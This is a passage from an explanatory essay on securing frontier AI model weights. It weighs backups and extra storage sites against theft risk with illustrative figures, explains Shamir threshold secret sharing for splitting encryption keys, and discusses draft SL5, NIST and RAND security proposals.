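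Despite this omission, the final standard will probably require backups and an alternate storage site. The draft is a partial overlay (a set of additions to existing rules) and covers only measures that companies need to plan years ahead. The complete version will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers cloud systems that hold secret information. Impact Level 6 incorporates the government's strictest general rules for cloud services, which require both backups and an alternate site.

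Leaving backups until later still creates a practical problem, because a second secure facility takes years to plan and build. A company that builds one enclave for 2028 and then learns that it needs an alternate site may have nowhere suitable to put the backup.

The unofficial web copy of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), marked as updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1, with 43 controls in ten families. The questions still listed on the accompanying *Open Questions* page include whether long-distance links between enclaves can be made safe, what the bandwidth caps should be, and how to keep power, cooling and fire suppression separate between sites. That separation would matter if two secure buildings stood on one campus.

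Some of the draft's security measures can reduce availability. The encryption devices should fail closed, meaning they block all traffic when they break. A link with two such devices needs both to work, so it is down about twice as long as a link with one. The same is true of a training job that needs two sites rather than one. A second pair of devices on a separate cable would restore availability, and the Task Force lists such arrangements among its open questions.

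The AI processors in an enclave must also detect tampering, and they may respond by erasing sensitive data. Erasing the data protects it from a thief who opens the machine, but if every site used the same processors, a faulty update could trigger the erasure everywhere. A backup on a disconnected disk would survive, which is another reason to keep one outside the machines that run the model.

NIST published its own draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputing centres and looks for gaps in security. It covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, power, cooling, supply chains and staff to related work, so it omits most of the physical causes that could make two sites fail together.

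NIST's description of storage also assumes a more connected data centre than the Task Force does. The storage has several tiers, from local disks to large object stores, and the centre takes in data from external systems and may share models with outsiders. NIST intends the analysis as groundwork for later guidelines, so developers cannot yet use it as a finished standard for secrecy or backups.

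### What a third copy costs in secrecy

The argument for few sites becomes clearer with numbers. Take the earlier example in which each site has a 1% yearly chance of being lost, and a tenth of that risk comes from a cause that destroys every site. Now suppose that each site also has a 0.5% yearly chance of a successful theft, independent of the others. That figure is purely illustrative, since nobody outside the companies has good data on thefts of weights, and the companies may not know of every one. If s is the yearly chance of theft at one site, the chance that a thief gets at least one of n copies is:

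1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Copies, each at its own site | Yearly chance of losing them all | Yearly chance of theft from at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.108% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0.100% | 1.49% |
| 4 | 0.100% | 1.99% |

A second copy cuts the chance of total loss by 0.89 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 0.50 points, so it is worth having unless theft would be at least 1.8 times as bad as total loss. A third copy raises the chance of theft by almost as much but cuts the chance of total loss by only 0.008 points, so it is worth having only if total loss would be at least 62 times as bad as theft.

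For most unreleased frontier models, that condition is hard to meet. A company that loses all the weights can train the model again, at great expense. If a hostile state steals them, the company can't make them secret again. Many developers would consider theft several times worse than loss. On these figures, they should not keep a second copy if it is as exposed as the first.

The calculation depends heavily on where the third copy is. If the shared cause is a war in one region and the third site is outside it, the chance of losing all three copies falls to about 0.001%, because the distant site would have to suffer its own accident in the same year. This makes the third copy about 13 times as valuable, and it becomes worthwhile if total loss would be more than 4.6 times as bad as theft. A company with two copies in the same danger zone would do better to move one of them out, which gives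 most of the benefit without adding a site.

Thefts can share causes too. An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to reach every site, in which case more copies add less risk. If half of each site's theft risk came from a shared weakness like this, the third copy would add 0.25 points instead of 0.50. Total loss would still have to be about 31 times as bad as theft to justify the third copy.

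The 0.5% is unlikely to be the same at every site, because a capable spy looks for the weakest one. A badly guarded third site could add more risk than the first two together. This favours RAND's rule of approving each new copy individually over any fixed limit on the number of copies.

### Offline copies and split keys

A backup can be less exposed than a working system. Machines that run a model need the weights in usable form, a network connection, and staff who update the software. An encrypted disk in a safe needs none of these. If the disk has a 0.05% yearly chance of theft, a tenth of the chance at a working site, adding it as a second copy raises the total chance of theft from 0.50% to 0.55%. The disk is then worth having unless theft would be more than about 18 times as bad as losing the weights.

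This is the strongest reply to the case for a single copy, but it depends on how the developer stores the key. A key held in one place can be lost, as with the key services discussed earlier, and each additional copy gives thieves another target. With threshold secret sharing, the developer can avoid this choice by splitting the key among three holders so that any two can rebuild it, as in the earlier example of copies held abroad.

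Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any two of three people rebuild a secret number s, the developer picks a random number a and a prime number p, and gives person x the value:

f(x) = s + ax (mod p)

"Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. If the secret is 7, a is 4 and p is 13, the first person gets 11, the second gets 2 (the remainder of 15), and the third gets 6 (the remainder of 19). Two points determine a straight line, so any two people can work out its starting value, which is the secret. For example, going from the first person's 11 to the second person's 2 means subtracting 9, which is the same as adding 4 mod 13. Subtracting that 4 from 11 gives 7.

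The first person alone knows only that s + a leaves the remainder 11. Every secret from 0 to 12 fits, each with a different a, and all are equally likely. The share contains no information about the secret, so a faster computer would not help. A real system uses a prime larger than any 256-bit key. To require three people instead of two, the developer adds a term in x², because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

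Using the same illustrative risks for each holder, and assuming that they are independent, the possible arrangements for one key are:

| Who holds the key | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One person has all of it | 0.5% | 1% |
| Three people each have all of it | 1.5% | 0.0001% |
| Three people have shares, any two needed | 0.0075% | 0.03% |
| Three people have shares, all needed | 0.00001% | 3% |

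Requiring two of three shares lowers the risk of both theft and loss compared with a single holder. If a tenth of each risk came from a shared cause, theft would rise to about 0.06% and loss to 0.12%, so the holders should not use the same building or password manager. The developer can then store the encrypted weights in several vaults, because a thief who takes a disk still needs two shares to decrypt it.

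A spy might steal one share this year and another in five years. To guard against this, the developer can issue new shares of the same secret from time to time, using a different random number each time. If a becomes 9 in the example, the second person's share changes from 2 to 12. A thief who combines that with the first person's old share of 11 gets 10 instead of 7. The holders have to destroy their old shares, since any two of those would still reveal the secret.

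Thiergart and colleagues already require two people to authorise operations on weights, and they suggest split cryptographic keys as one way to enforce this. At least one of the two must have the highest clearance, so the simplest arrangement would give shares only to people with that clearance. Splitting the key is probably compatible with RAND's ban on key recovery, because combining any two of the three shares is the normal way to open the file, and the only way. If two shares are lost, the key cannot be recovered, as RAND intends.

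As with a split file, the protection ends once staff decrypt the weights, so the method suits a backup that they open once or twice a year for a drill.

### Models already at many sites

The case for few sites is also weaker for models that a company sells worldwide. If ten sites serve a model and each has the 0.5% annual theft risk, the chance of at least one theft is 4.9% a year. An offline backup would barely change that risk, though the company hardly needs one while the service is running. OpenAI was in this position with o3, which it was already selling to the public when Los Alamos started running it.

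The Task Force's rules make most sense for unreleased models, whose secrecy is more valuable because competitors and foreign states have not yet been able to use them. These models also most need a deliberate backup, because they have no customer-facing copies to fall back on.

A company that wanted to sell a covered model would have to run it outside the isolated network, because customers cannot reach an enclave over the internet. RAND proposes sealed devices for this, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks use to handle cryptographic keys without revealing them. The devices would answer requests and allow limited further training, but have no command that outputs the weights. A company could then put many copies near its customers with much less risk of theft at each site. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

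These devices would keep a service running after the loss of a site, but they would make poor archives because a device that never releases the weights cannot restore them to a new training cluster. RAND also left open whether one device should be able to copy its contents to another. If a shared fault disabled every device, the company would still need an encrypted disk in a vault and two people with shares of the key to recover the weights.
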